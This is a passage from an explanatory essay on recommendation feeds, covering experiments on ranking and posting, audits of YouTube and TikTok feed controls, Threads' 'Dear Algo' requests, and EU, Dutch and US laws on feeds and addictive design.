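A test that assigns people individually would show an increase of about one post. Participants with and without the feature have the same mix of friends, so comparing the two groups cancels out what they gain from those friends. Running the test for longer doesn't help, because the later rounds reach both groups equally.

Assigning clusters of friends together recovers part of what is missing. Let $s$ be the strength of the response to friends, one half in this example, and let $\phi$ be the share of friendships that fall inside a cluster. If people have roughly equal numbers of friends, the measured effect as a share of the true one is about

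$$\frac{1-s}{1-s\phi}$$

If 90% of friendships fall inside clusters, the test measures 91% of the true effect. Real networks can be much harder to divide. When Saint-Jacques and colleagues split LinkedIn into 10,000 clusters of similar size, people still had about 80% of their connections outside their own cluster. With only 20% of connections inside clusters ($\phi=0.2$), the formula gives 56% of the true effect, barely better than the 50% from assigning people individually.

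Trencséni's main model sets no limit on how strongly people can stimulate one another, and above a certain strength posting grows forever. A second version avoids this by giving each additional post that someone sees less influence than the one before, and in it, individual tests still miss part of the effect. Neither version includes people losing interest because nobody replies. The formula therefore describes a test that gets only the size of the effect wrong, but competition for friends' attention could make the direction wrong too.

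### Whole friendship networks for a year

An experiment that could settle the question would assign whole friendship networks to different feeds and keep them there for a year or more. A platform would need to find groups whose members are mostly connected to each other, such as isolated towns or universities. Meta has run a network experiment that grouped users by geography. A long experiment also needs groups that stay stable even though friendships change, and LinkedIn advises its staff not to use clusters more than a month old.

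Some towns would keep the ranked feed and others would get a chronological one. A third set could get friends' posts newest first, followed by strangers' posts, so that the feed never ran out. If people in the third set commented more than people with the plain chronological feed, a shortage of posts would explain some of the difference that Guess and colleagues found. In a fourth set, the platform would assign feeds person by person, as existing experiments do. Comparing the person-by-person results with the differences between whole towns would show how much of the effect comes from changes in friends' behaviour.

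The platform would need to count original posts, comments, likes, reshares and private messages separately. It should include people who leave the app, since otherwise a feed that drove away everyone who seldom posts would appear to have increased posting per person. It would also need to record how many friends saw each post and how many replied. If posting fell in the ranked towns only after replies did, a shrinking audience would be a more convincing explanation than a general change in habits.

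Such an experiment would need a large sample. Saint-Jacques and colleagues had to assign about 10 million people in order to study 200,000, and comparing whole towns yields even fewer independent observations. A year with a different feed might also considerably reduce viewing time on the platform.

If people individually assigned to the ranked feed posted more than their neighbours, but wholly ranked towns posted less than wholly chronological ones, ranking would be reducing posting through its effect on friends. If both kinds of town posted equally little, ranking would probably not be keeping posting low today. It could still have helped cause the decline, because people might not resume a habit they had lost, just as X users kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm. The platform could check this by looking separately at people who joined during the experiment,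 who would not have spent years with ranked feeds.

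## Can users steer their feeds?

Our cook is tired of lentils and wants her feed to show something else. Most apps have buttons for this, but a button gives her control only if she can find it, using it changes the feed, and the change lasts.

### Who finds the buttons

YouTube users can dislike a video, delete it from their watch history, or choose "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" from a menu beside a recommendation. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) surveyed 300 American adults about these controls. The survey included screenshots so that respondents didn't need to know the controls by name, and the answers were weighted by age and sex to represent adult YouTube users.

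| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it on unwanted videos | Effectiveness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| Not interested | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| Don't recommend channel | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

The usage figures cover only people who knew about the control and had received unwanted recommendations. Multiplying the first two columns suggests that about 46% of people with unwanted recommendations have pressed "Not interested" and about 28% have blocked a channel. The best-known button is the one its users consider least effective. Liu and colleagues recruited people through a paid-survey website, so the participants may know more about apps than most users.

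TikTok has a "Not interested" button too, but users have to open the Share menu or hold a finger on the video to see it. People who don't know this can only swipe away and hope that the app shows them fewer videos like it.

### Two tests of YouTube's controls

The largest test of YouTube's controls is Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022), for which 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on every recommended video. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own controls in the background, chosen at random. Mozilla then counted how often YouTube recommended similar videos, with research assistants and a machine-learning model judging similarity.

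Blocking the channel on YouTube prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations, and deleting the video from the watch history prevented 29%. Disliking the video prevented 12%, and clicking "Not interested" prevented 11%. In December 2021, one volunteer rejected a video about what happened to the bones of a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week. Three months later, YouTube was still recommending videos about people who had swallowed things they shouldn't have.

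Liu and colleagues ran their own test in August 2022 with 140 automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four subjects: the alt-right, criticism of religion, the American political left or the American political right. It then spent 40 rounds trying to remove that subject from its recommendations using a single method. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and beside a video before and after these attempts.

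This time "Not interested" worked best, cutting the subject's share of the homepage by 88% on average, compared with 77% for deleting watched videos and 49% for blocking channels. In accounts that only refreshed the page, the share rose by 32%. The samples were small, with 50 recommendations for each method and subject (ten for each of five accounts). For criticism of religion, "Not interested" reduced the count from 21 of 50 recommendations to one.

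No method clearly changed the recommendations beside a video. However, the researchers tested this only by opening videos on the unwanted subject, and someone who opens a political video can expect to see more politics next to it.

The same button was 11% effective in one study and 88% effective in the other. Mozilla's volunteers rejected individual videos and otherwise used YouTube as they liked, so they may have watched similar videos in between. The automated accounts simulated one interest and no other habits, and could press the button up to 40 times. "Not interested" seems to work much better for someone who uses it relentlessly than for someone who uses it now and then.

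The two studies also had different results for blocking channels, perhaps because they measured different things. After the automated accounts blocked channels, those channels made up at most 2% of the accounts' recommendations, but other channels on the same subject made up 16% to 24%. Blocking a channel should work well against a series like the one about unwise meals, if it all comes from one channel, but badly against a subject that hundreds of channels cover. The people in Liu and colleagues' survey still rated blocking above "Not interested". It is probably easier to notice that a channel has gone than that a subject has become rarer.

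A YouTube spokesperson objected to Mozilla's report, saying that the platform's controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers, according to 9to5Google. If so, some of the recommendations Mozilla counted as failures were ones YouTube meant to keep. But a user who presses "Not interested" on a video about lentils can't tell whether she is rejecting the video, its creator or lentils in general. If she wants to stop seeing lentil videos and the button rejects only that one, it works as designed but doesn't give her the control she wanted.

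### TikTok accounts with the same past

A more recent audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens after a user stops pressing the button. The researchers ran TikTok's phone app on simulated Android devices. To copy an account's history, they recorded the data that the app sends to TikTok as the account watches or skips videos, then sent the same data from a new account. Four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos got about as many cooking videos as the original, and many more than accounts with no history. If two clones later receive different feeds, the cause should be what they did after the copying, apart from some randomness in TikTok's choices.

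The main experiment had three phases, each 200 videos long:

1. An account searches for a topic and watches the first 25 results. It then scrolls through 200 videos on the For You page, watching every video on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds.
2. The researchers make four clones of the account. Two of them skip everything. The other two watch each video on the topic and then press "Not interested".
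3. One clone from each pair carries on as before. The other goes back to watching every video on the topic.

Kaplan and colleagues did this 15 times, five each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. They used ChatGPT to classify whether each video was on the topic, and its classifications matched those of human raters about 95% of the time.

TikTok's feed quickly adjusted to what accounts watched. In the first phase, 89 of the 200 videos shown to accounts that watched cooking were about cooking. Accounts that watched betting also received 89 videos on their topic, and those that watched fitness received 76. Accounts that skipped everything received 17 cooking videos and three on each of the other topics.

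The clearest figures on getting rid of a topic come from a separate test, which covered only cooking. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for clones that skipped everything (a 47.5% reduction), and 4.75% for clones that pressed "Not interested" (an 84.4% reduction). The 4.75% share was not statistically different from that of an account with no history. Each share comes from two accounts and 400 videos, so 4.75% represents 19 cooking videos.

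Across the 15 runs, both methods made the topic less common over time. "Not interested" worked clearly better than skipping in ten runs and about as well in the other five. The comparison may understate how well the button can work, because these accounts watched each unwanted video before rejecting it, and TikTok treats watching as a sign of interest. Someone who pressed the button after two seconds might get rid of the topic faster, though Kaplan and colleagues didn't test this.

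These results are compatible with Masood and colleagues' finding that TikTok doesn't respond to what a user has just done, because a feed can change a great deal over 200 videos without reacting to any one tap.

### When the unwanted videos return

In the third phase, Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when an account that had gone back to watching the topic received significantly more of it than its twin, which was still rejecting it.

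| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The test for a relapse was strict. If the twin received four videos on the topic out of 200, the other account would have needed at least 15 to count as having relapsed, so the table probably leaves out some smaller increases.

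A relapse may not be a failure. Suppose the cook spends a month rejecting recipes, then invites friends to dinner and starts watching them again. If the feed kept hiding recipes, it would no longer match what she wants. But suppose a man who has given up gambling presses "Not interested" on every betting video for weeks, then watches several late one night. He pressed the button to protect himself from nights like that, much as Allcott and colleagues' participants set limits on their own phone use. If betting videos fill his feed again, TikTok has followed his latest behaviour and overridden the instruction he cared about.

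TikTok would log the same behaviour for both of them. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the man's button presses would come from his deliberate self and his viewing from his impulsive one, but the log records only that an account rejected a topic and then watched it. The button's name, "Not interested", makes the log harder to interpret, because some people press it on videos that interest them very much. One person in Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues' *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021) hid videos that were tempting but not educational.

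The experiment also can't show whether TikTok retains the old interest after a user rejects it. Testing that would require comparing the old account with a new one that starts watching cooking videos. If cooking videos returned to the old account faster than they reached the new one, TikTok would have kept the earlier interest despite the rejection. If both took equally long, TikTok would be treating the interest as new. The result doesn't show that watching a single video brings a topic back either, because the relapsing accounts watched every video on the topic that appeared during a whole phase.

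The relapse rate after "Not interested" may be lower partly because the accounts had fewer chances to relapse. An account can show renewed interest only in videos it still receives, and few were left after 200 videos of rejection. The same may be true of betting, which was rare in ordinary feeds to begin with.

A platform could let people say how long they want a rejection to last, so that our cook could choose a month and the former gambler could make his permanent. TikTok already has keyword filters, which sound closer to what he needs, but Kaplan and colleagues didn't test them. They also warn that real users have many interests and are less persistent than software, so someone who says the button does nothing may be describing their own feed accurately. Any audit can also go out of date. Social media companies don't always tell users when they make major changes to their algorithms, according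 to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

### What makes people feel in control

Lukoff and colleagues asked 120 Americans who used YouTube's phone app to name three things about it that made them feel most in control of their time and three that made them feel least in control. The table shows how often they named the main features and how many of those mentions were complaints.

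| Feature | Mentions | Share saying "less in control" |
|---|---|---|
| Playlists | 39 | 0% |
| Subscriptions | 35 | 0% |
| Search | 36 | 33% |
| Recommendations | 128 | 77% |
| Autoplay | 32 | 87% |
| Adverts | 55 | 98% |

People felt most in control when they had chosen something in advance. Several also described the end of a playlist as a good place to stop. Most complaints about search were about irrelevant results, which forced people to keep scrolling.

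Participants mentioned uninteresting recommendations 42 times, each time saying that these made them feel less in control. Their 45 mentions of interesting recommendations were split almost evenly, with 24 negative. Some participants liked an algorithm that knew their tastes, while others found good suggestions hard to refuse and kept watching "just one more". Better predictions should therefore remove complaints about uninteresting recommendations, but could lead to more complaints about ones that are hard to refuse.

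These counts reflect what came to mind, not how much control anyone had. People can feel in control when they aren't, as the research on buttons that do nothing shows. Someone might feel in charge of a playlist made up entirely of videos that YouTube had suggested.

People also don't always want more control. In a second study, Lukoff and colleagues showed 13 YouTube users designs that offered different levels of control. Participants preferred more control when they wanted something specific, such as a recipe, and less when they wanted to relax. Someone who lets the feed choose after work may therefore be using it as they intended.

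### Users who train the algorithm

Many people who never open a settings page still try to steer. They like, skip or linger partly because of what they think the algorithm will do next. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, describe the difference between these users and naive ones as a difference in how far ahead they plan. A strategic user chooses her behaviour to maximise

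$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(B_t, Z_t)\right]$$

Here $Z_t$ is the item she receives at step $t$, $B_t$ is what she does with it, $U$ is the value she gets and $T$ is the number of steps she plans for. If $T$ is 1, she does whatever she enjoys most now. If $T$ is larger, she may give up some enjoyment now for a better feed later. Suppose watching a dal video is worth 2 to our cook, but she expects it to bring five more, each worth 1 less to her than the item it replaces. If she skips it, she gives up 2 now and avoids losing 5 later, so she comes out 3 ahead.

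Cen and colleagues tested whether people do this, using their own music player. The 657 participants in the final sample each listened to two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip songs. The researchers told half of them that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the study was about the music people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing new. The player actually chose songs at random, so any difference between the groups had to come from what participants believed.

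Participants who thought that likes mattered most used the like and dislike buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for those who thought listening time mattered most. Telling people that an algorithm tracks their likes may be close to asking them to press the button, so the promise of recommendations, which didn't mention any particular behaviour, is a better test. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have sacrificed some listening to give the algorithm more information, although the prospect of a reward may also have made them more attentive in general.

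Older participants adapted about as much as younger ones. Frequent users of music apps responded more strongly to the promise than occasional users did, perhaps because they care more about good recommendations.

Cen and colleagues then asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their own algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. The 47% is a rough figure because ChatGPT sorted the written answers in ten separate sessions, and its results varied with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

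Some participants "liked" a Blink-182 song they didn't enjoy, hoping for more music in the same style. Others watched videos in a private browser window, or kept several YouTube accounts so that a friend's link wouldn't affect their recommendations. One played things they disliked and left the room, to stop YouTube from pigeonholing them.

*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* calls this kind of behaviour "intentional implicit feedback". Interviewees mostly used buttons such as "Not interested" to remove unsuitable content, but relied on deliberate clicks and skips when they wanted more variety. That makes some sense, since few apps have a button for requesting variety.

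This is good evidence that users aren't wholly passive. Someone can post nothing, search for nothing and still try to shape her feed with every swipe. It doesn't show that these efforts succeed. Cen and colleagues' player ignored what people did, so they couldn't measure whether training improves recommendations. Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that skipping does reduce a topic, but skipping for the sake of variety could easily have the wrong effect. When our cook skips a good dal video because she has seen enough of them this week, the system may treat the skip as a sign that she dislikes dal. A platform could also misread an increase in likes after a ranking change as approval, if users were pressing the button more to correct the new feed.

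Some people also try to steer other people's feeds. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence what others saw. Readers on TikTok, for instance, have organised to boost books by marginalised authors. This can work because many systems use one person's reactions to predict another's. Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a group with mainstream tastes can improve a minority's recommendations if its members engage with a niche item more than they personally want to. If they overdo it, the system starts to wrongly treat them as people with niche tastes.

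### Writing to the algorithm

Users who train a feed through likes and skips can only react to what it shows them. Meta now lets people on Threads, its text-based social network, write down what they want. A user can post "Dear Algo" and a request, repost someone else's request to adopt it, or add one privately in the settings.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dear Algo*, explain how a request becomes a change in the feed. They use the example of someone who asks for more analysis of women's basketball but fewer score spoilers. A language model first splits the request into things the user wants and things she doesn't. The system matches each one to the nearest label in a fixed vocabulary that Meta uses to describe posts. It then combines the labels into a search plan:

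$$\text{plan}=v_1 \text{ AND } v_2 \text{ AND NOT } v_3$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the labels for the content she wants, and $v_3$ is the label for spoilers. Threads uses the plan to fetch matching posts, and another language model may check and reorder a few of them. The posts then enter the ordinary ranking process alongside candidates from other sources. A request lasts seven days, and Threads can rerun the plan as new posts arrive, so the user doesn't have to repeat herself.

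The plan loses some of the request's meaning. The user asked for fewer spoilers, but the plan excludes every post labelled as a spoiler. If the vocabulary doesn't cover a request, the system may produce no plan and use its usual methods instead.

Meta reports a precision of 94.4% for the AI judge it uses to grade posts as relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant to a request. This is not the share of posts that matched what people asked for. Human raters checked 296 pairs of requests and posts. The judge had labelled 89 of them relevant. The final human labels were "relevant" for 84 of these (94.4%) and "partly relevant" for the other five. The judge identified only 84 of the 176 pairs that humans considered relevant. The raters often disagreed with one another, and combining their ratings in other ways gives a precision of 86% to 88%.

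Wang and colleagues used the same judge to compare two versions of the service. For each request, they randomly divided the candidate posts between the standard method and one in which a language model checked them again. Over the first three days, 4.78% of posts from the standard method were irrelevant, compared with 2.80% with the extra check. The share of fully relevant posts was 65.6% with the standard method and 67.8% with the extra check. The experiment shows that the extra check helps a little, but it doesn't measure how much writing a request changes someone's feed, because both versions acted on the request. The version with the extra check also supplied only about one post for every 14 from the standard method, so part of its advantage may come from being more selective.

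People visited Threads more in the week after making a request than in the week before. Visits rose by 6.4% among those who posted a request, 4.2% among those who reposted one and 8.6% among those who made one privately. Wang and colleagues had no comparison group and don't claim that the requests caused the increase. A basketball fan is most likely to ask for more basketball as the playoffs begin, when she would be opening the app more often anyway. People may also make requests when they are unusually interested in Threads or unusually annoyed with it. To find the cause, Meta would have to accept everyone's requests but act on only a random half of them. Wang and colleagues propose a similar experiment.

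The three groups together contained about 131,000 people. That is few for an app with hundreds of millions of users, but it isn't an adoption rate, because the study included only people who met its conditions. A public request is also a post, so if Dear Algo became popular, it could raise the number of people who post on Threads without anyone saying more to their friends.

### Sliders, topics and a choice of feeds

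Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* that existing controls often work like on/off switches. They designed a mock version of TikTok with finer controls. Sliders set how much the feed relies on searches, viewing or friends' activity, and another setting favours either recent or long-term behaviour. A diary shows users how their actions have changed their feed, which would help people who now have to guess whether a button worked. The 19 people who tried the design could comment on it, but the sliders had no real algorithm behind them, so the study can't show whether such controls would change a feed as promised.

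Instagram's simpler approach, the "Your Algo" page, shows users the topics that the app predicts they like and lets them ask for more or less of each. This at least lets users see the guesses they may want to correct. An audit with cloned accounts could test whether removing "cooking" there has more effect than repeatedly pressing "Not interested", and how long any difference lasts.

Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles X, lets people choose their feed. They can read a chronological feed or add feeds that other people have built, such as one that collects posts about birds. The choice lasts until the user changes it, and lingering on posts about food won't turn a feed about birds into one about food. But a user who likes a feed except for its many photographs of pigeons may have to find another one or build their own.

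A choice of feeds changes little if nearly everyone stays with the one the app opens on. Few Twitter users opted out of the algorithmic feed in 2022, but once the chronological feed had its own tab, about a quarter of Gauthier and colleagues' participants were using it. The two groups of users weren't comparable, but a visible tab probably attracts more people than a setting they have to look for. For Bluesky, the most useful figure would be the share of reading time people spend outside the feeds they were given when they joined, which might not change even if the number of feeds on offer grew for years.

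## What do laws on feeds require, and what have they changed?

Instagram users in the Netherlands who chose the chronological feed used to lose it every time they closed the app. Meta changed this in January 2026 because a court had ordered it to. Bluesky, by comparison, keeps a user's chosen feed until they pick another.

The court applied the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms. Laws on feeds require companies to explain how they rank content, offer a feed that doesn't depend on the user's profile, or restrict designs that prolong use. Only the design restrictions can affect someone who never opens a menu, and only if they apply by default.

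### Explanations and unprofiled feeds

The law firm Freshfields summarises Article 27 of the DSA as a duty to disclose the main parameters of a recommender system and give users the option to modify them. Both requirements are fairly weak. A platform must state its most important criteria and why some matter more than others, but it doesn't have to give numbers, so it can call watch time a strong signal without publishing its weight. If it offers several ways of ordering content, it must let users switch between them easily in the part of the app where the content appears, but Article 27 doesn't require it to offer more than one.

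Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from personal data, for example to predict their interests. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the article's text.

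A feed that doesn't use profiling doesn't have to be chronological. TikTok announced in 2023 that Europeans who turned personalisation off would see videos popular in their area and around the world. If our cook did this, her feed would stop adapting to her behaviour, but other people's reactions would still largely determine what she saw. Article 38 gives her some control over her feed, but she could still wait for content instead of looking for it.

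The European Data Protection Board (2025) adds in its guidelines that platforms should present the options equally and not nudge people towards the profiled one. It says platforms should also stop collecting data for profiling while the non-profiled option is active.

China has had a similar rule since March 2022. Companies must offer either an option that doesn't target personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. If a user switches them off, the company must stop recommending immediately. Companies must also publicise the basic principles of their systems, and may not use models that induce addiction.

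### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

Facebook and Instagram offered a feed that wasn't based on profiling, but it was hard to find. Both apps also went back to the profiled feed at the start of each session and when users moved between sections, according to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026). Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025, shortly before a parliamentary election.

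On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that this breached Articles 27 and 38. The judge reasoned that users choose the unprofiled feed deliberately, and that moving to another section doesn't mean they have decided to undo that choice. Making people choose repeatedly, the judge said, leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. The court ordered Meta to keep users' choices when they change section or close the app, and to make the option easy to reach on the home pages and in Reels. It gave Meta two weeks to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay.

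Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months. The appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year, so the old design was still in use during the election on 29 October. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, three months after the ruling.

According to Bits of Freedom (2026), Meta withdrew its substantive objections one working day before the appeal hearing, leaving little dispute about feeds, and mainly argued that the case was no longer urgent. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order on 10 March in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026). It also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, partly because Meta would have reached the old limit in 50 days at €100,000 a day.

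Bits of Freedom lost on some points. It argued that users wouldn't understand the small downward arrow beside "For You" on Instagram's iPhone app, but the court considered the arrow a familiar sign for a menu. It also complained that the unprofiled version lacked essential functions. The court didn't consider this complaint because the group had attached no claim to it, so users can still get a worse app even if their choice of the unprofiled version lasts.

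The ruling is provisional and covers only the Netherlands. Meta plans full proceedings, and a spokesperson told Reuters that the company was "confident in our compliance with the DSA", as PYMNTS reports. In May, Bits of Freedom said that Meta had also gone to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews how lower courts applied the law but doesn't reassess the facts. The case was still pending when Fabbri wrote in late July. If Meta wins, the design used in the rest of the EU could return to the Netherlands.

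Other groups have made similar complaints elsewhere. GFF (2025), a German civil liberties organisation, objected that Meta does not let people make the unprofiled feed their default. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, complained that YouTube's unprofiled option is counter-intuitive and hard to access.

### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, has focused on designs that prolong use. In 2026 it issued four sets of preliminary findings on two companies' designs and the protection of minors.

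| Date | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations |
| July | TikTok | Protection of minors |
| 10 July | Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed |

Preliminary findings are accusations that the company can answer before the Commission decides. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require the largest platforms to assess the serious risks their systems create and take reasonable measures to reduce them. The DSA doesn't ban infinite scroll or autoplay, and the February, July and November cases about design largely concern whether platforms met these requirements.

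In February the Commission argued that TikTok could put users in "autopilot mode" by constantly rewarding them with new videos. A fine could reach 6% of the worldwide turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's owner (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). ByteDance reportedly hoped for turnover of $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The Commission made a similar argument against Meta in July, which Euronews described as a demand to remove the features (*EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026).

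The November case deals with ranking more directly. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, even if it is about sadness, isolation or body image. Kaplan and colleagues found in their audit that TikTok does respond this way to ordinary topics such as cooking. That serves our cook well, but it could be dangerous for someone who lingers on videos about self-harm.

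Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials described the findings against TikTok as EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The officials said TikTok had identified some of the risks itself but hadn't analysed them properly or set up adequate safeguards. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, argues that the findings also have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds.

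### An off switch for autoplay and scrolling

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a more specific rule, the Digital Fairness Act. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the Act would replace an older consumer law and, together with a separate proposal on children, would be the first EU legislation to use the term "addictive design" in its binding provisions.

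Article 17 names features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for using an app day after day. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) summarises what companies would have to do as "largely, provide an off switch". The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

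The two versions leave people with the same options but would probably have very different effects. Far more people kept their like counts hidden when Meta made hiding the default than when they had to turn it on. If autoplay followed the same pattern, very few viewers would use an off switch. But a default of "off" probably wouldn't suit everyone either, since many participants in Schaffner and colleagues' Netflix study wanted autoplay back.

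Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for EDRi, notes that 58% of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in to such features. That figure excludes everyone who opposed action, and people who answer consultations usually care more than most about the subject. She also fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made consent choices difficult to navigate and users blamed the law. The proposal would partly address this by banning any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026).

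The proposal also clarifies that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects from unfair influence. An app could therefore break the law by manipulating someone into watching for another hour, even if she bought nothing.

These rules are not in force. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law entered into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

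The proposal on children, the EU KIDS Act of 17 September 2026, is stricter. It would set a minimum age of 15 for opening an account. Children from 13 could use a "mini account" through a parent's account for up to one hour a day, according to Smalley (2026) in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*. Dreyer stresses in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the age limit is a small part of the draft, which also contains mandatory design rules for social networks and video platforms. The European Parliament had asked for something similar in November 2025, when members called for a ban on the most harmful practices and for other addictive features, including infinite scrolling, to be off by default for minors, according to its *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*.

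### Minors' feeds in New York and California

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, forbid companies to give anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The laws define this as a feed that recommends or orders other users' posts based on information about the user or their device, regardless of how long anyone watches.

Both laws exempt search results and posts from accounts that the user has asked to see, so in effect they treat seeking content differently from waiting for it. A 15-year-old can search for motorcycle repair or follow a cook without anyone's permission, but the app can't use what she watched yesterday to pick today's videos. A feed of whatever is popular would still be legal.

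New York's attorney general proposed rules in September 2025, and the state's limits take effect 180 days after she issues the final version. California's law initially covers only users a company knows are minors. From January 2027, a company must reasonably determine that a user is an adult before giving them a personalised feed without a parent's consent.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law as a violation of free speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block the limits on feeds but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. The court reasoned that whether a feed expresses a company's views depends on how its algorithm works, and that a trade group couldn't establish this for all its members at once. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own cases.

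People who say they were harmed have also sued the companies. In a trial that began in Los Angeles in January 2026, a young woman said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. Her lawyers challenged the design of the apps, because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, with Meta responsible for 70%. Both companies disputed the verdict.

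The case was a test for thousands of similar claims, so it matters much more than the sum involved. But it didn't require either company to change its feed. The jury judged the effect of several features on one person, so its verdict can't show how much ranking contributed or how common such harm is.

### Speech, useful recommendations and other apps

The free speech objection is that choosing and ordering posts is a form of editing, which the state shouldn't control. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court accepted this for feeds that apply a platform's own content standards, but left open whether it holds for feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. When a company describes its feed as giving people what they want, the feed therefore looks less like the company's own speech. But a ranking formula always reflects some of the company's own decisions, such as X's choice to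 count a reply ten times as much as a like.

Supporters of the American laws can reply that the laws don't remove any posts, and that minors can still search for anything and follow anyone. That reply doesn't address the burden that age checks may place on adults. The Dutch appeal court treated a user's freedom to gather information as part of freedom of expression, which the right to choose a feed helps protect.

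Personalised feeds also help people find things they like, and restrictions could take that away. This is a weak objection to Article 38, which only adds an option. It is a stronger objection to the American limits, because a teenager whose parents never give consent loses the recommendations even if she values them. It would also apply to turning features off by default, though adults could turn them back on.

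ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects to addictive design as a category. It argues that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder, that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that defining addictive features as ones that lead to "compulsive" or "excessive" use might also cover books and television. The argument about diagnosis seems right, but a law could reasonably respond to other evidence without calling anyone an addict. Allcott and colleagues found that many people use social media more than they want to, and Schaffner and colleagues found that autoplay lengthens viewing. The objection to "excessive" is harder to answer, since 50 minutes might be too long for one viewer and exactly what another wanted.

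People may also move to other apps. In Meta's 2020 experiment, Instagram users with a chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, but those apps had kept their ranked feeds. A law that covers all large platforms gives people fewer alternatives, although Article 38 leaves out services below 45 million users. Age bans probably carry a greater risk of driving people elsewhere, because a ranking change lets users keep their accounts and friends, so they have less reason to leave. *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*, in The Parliament Magazine, cites a 2026 study finding that as many as 85% of young Australians had got round their country's ban, and a warning that such bans can shift risks to less regulated services.

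### How many people switch?

Apparently no one has published figures on how many Europeans use the unprofiled feeds that Article 38 guarantees, or how many people in China have switched recommendations off. Fabbri describes a call for tenders showing that in August 2025 the Commission was still looking for experts to model, among other things, how often users switch to an unprofiled feed or change other settings.

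California's law required companies to report each year how many minors used their services, how many had a parent's consent for an addictive feed, and how many had the protective settings on. A federal judge blocked that requirement in December 2024.

The closest evidence on take-up still comes from Twitter, where take-up was at most 10% for an opt-out setting and about a quarter for a visible tab. Neither figure measures what people do when a law requires an option that is easy to find and stays on.

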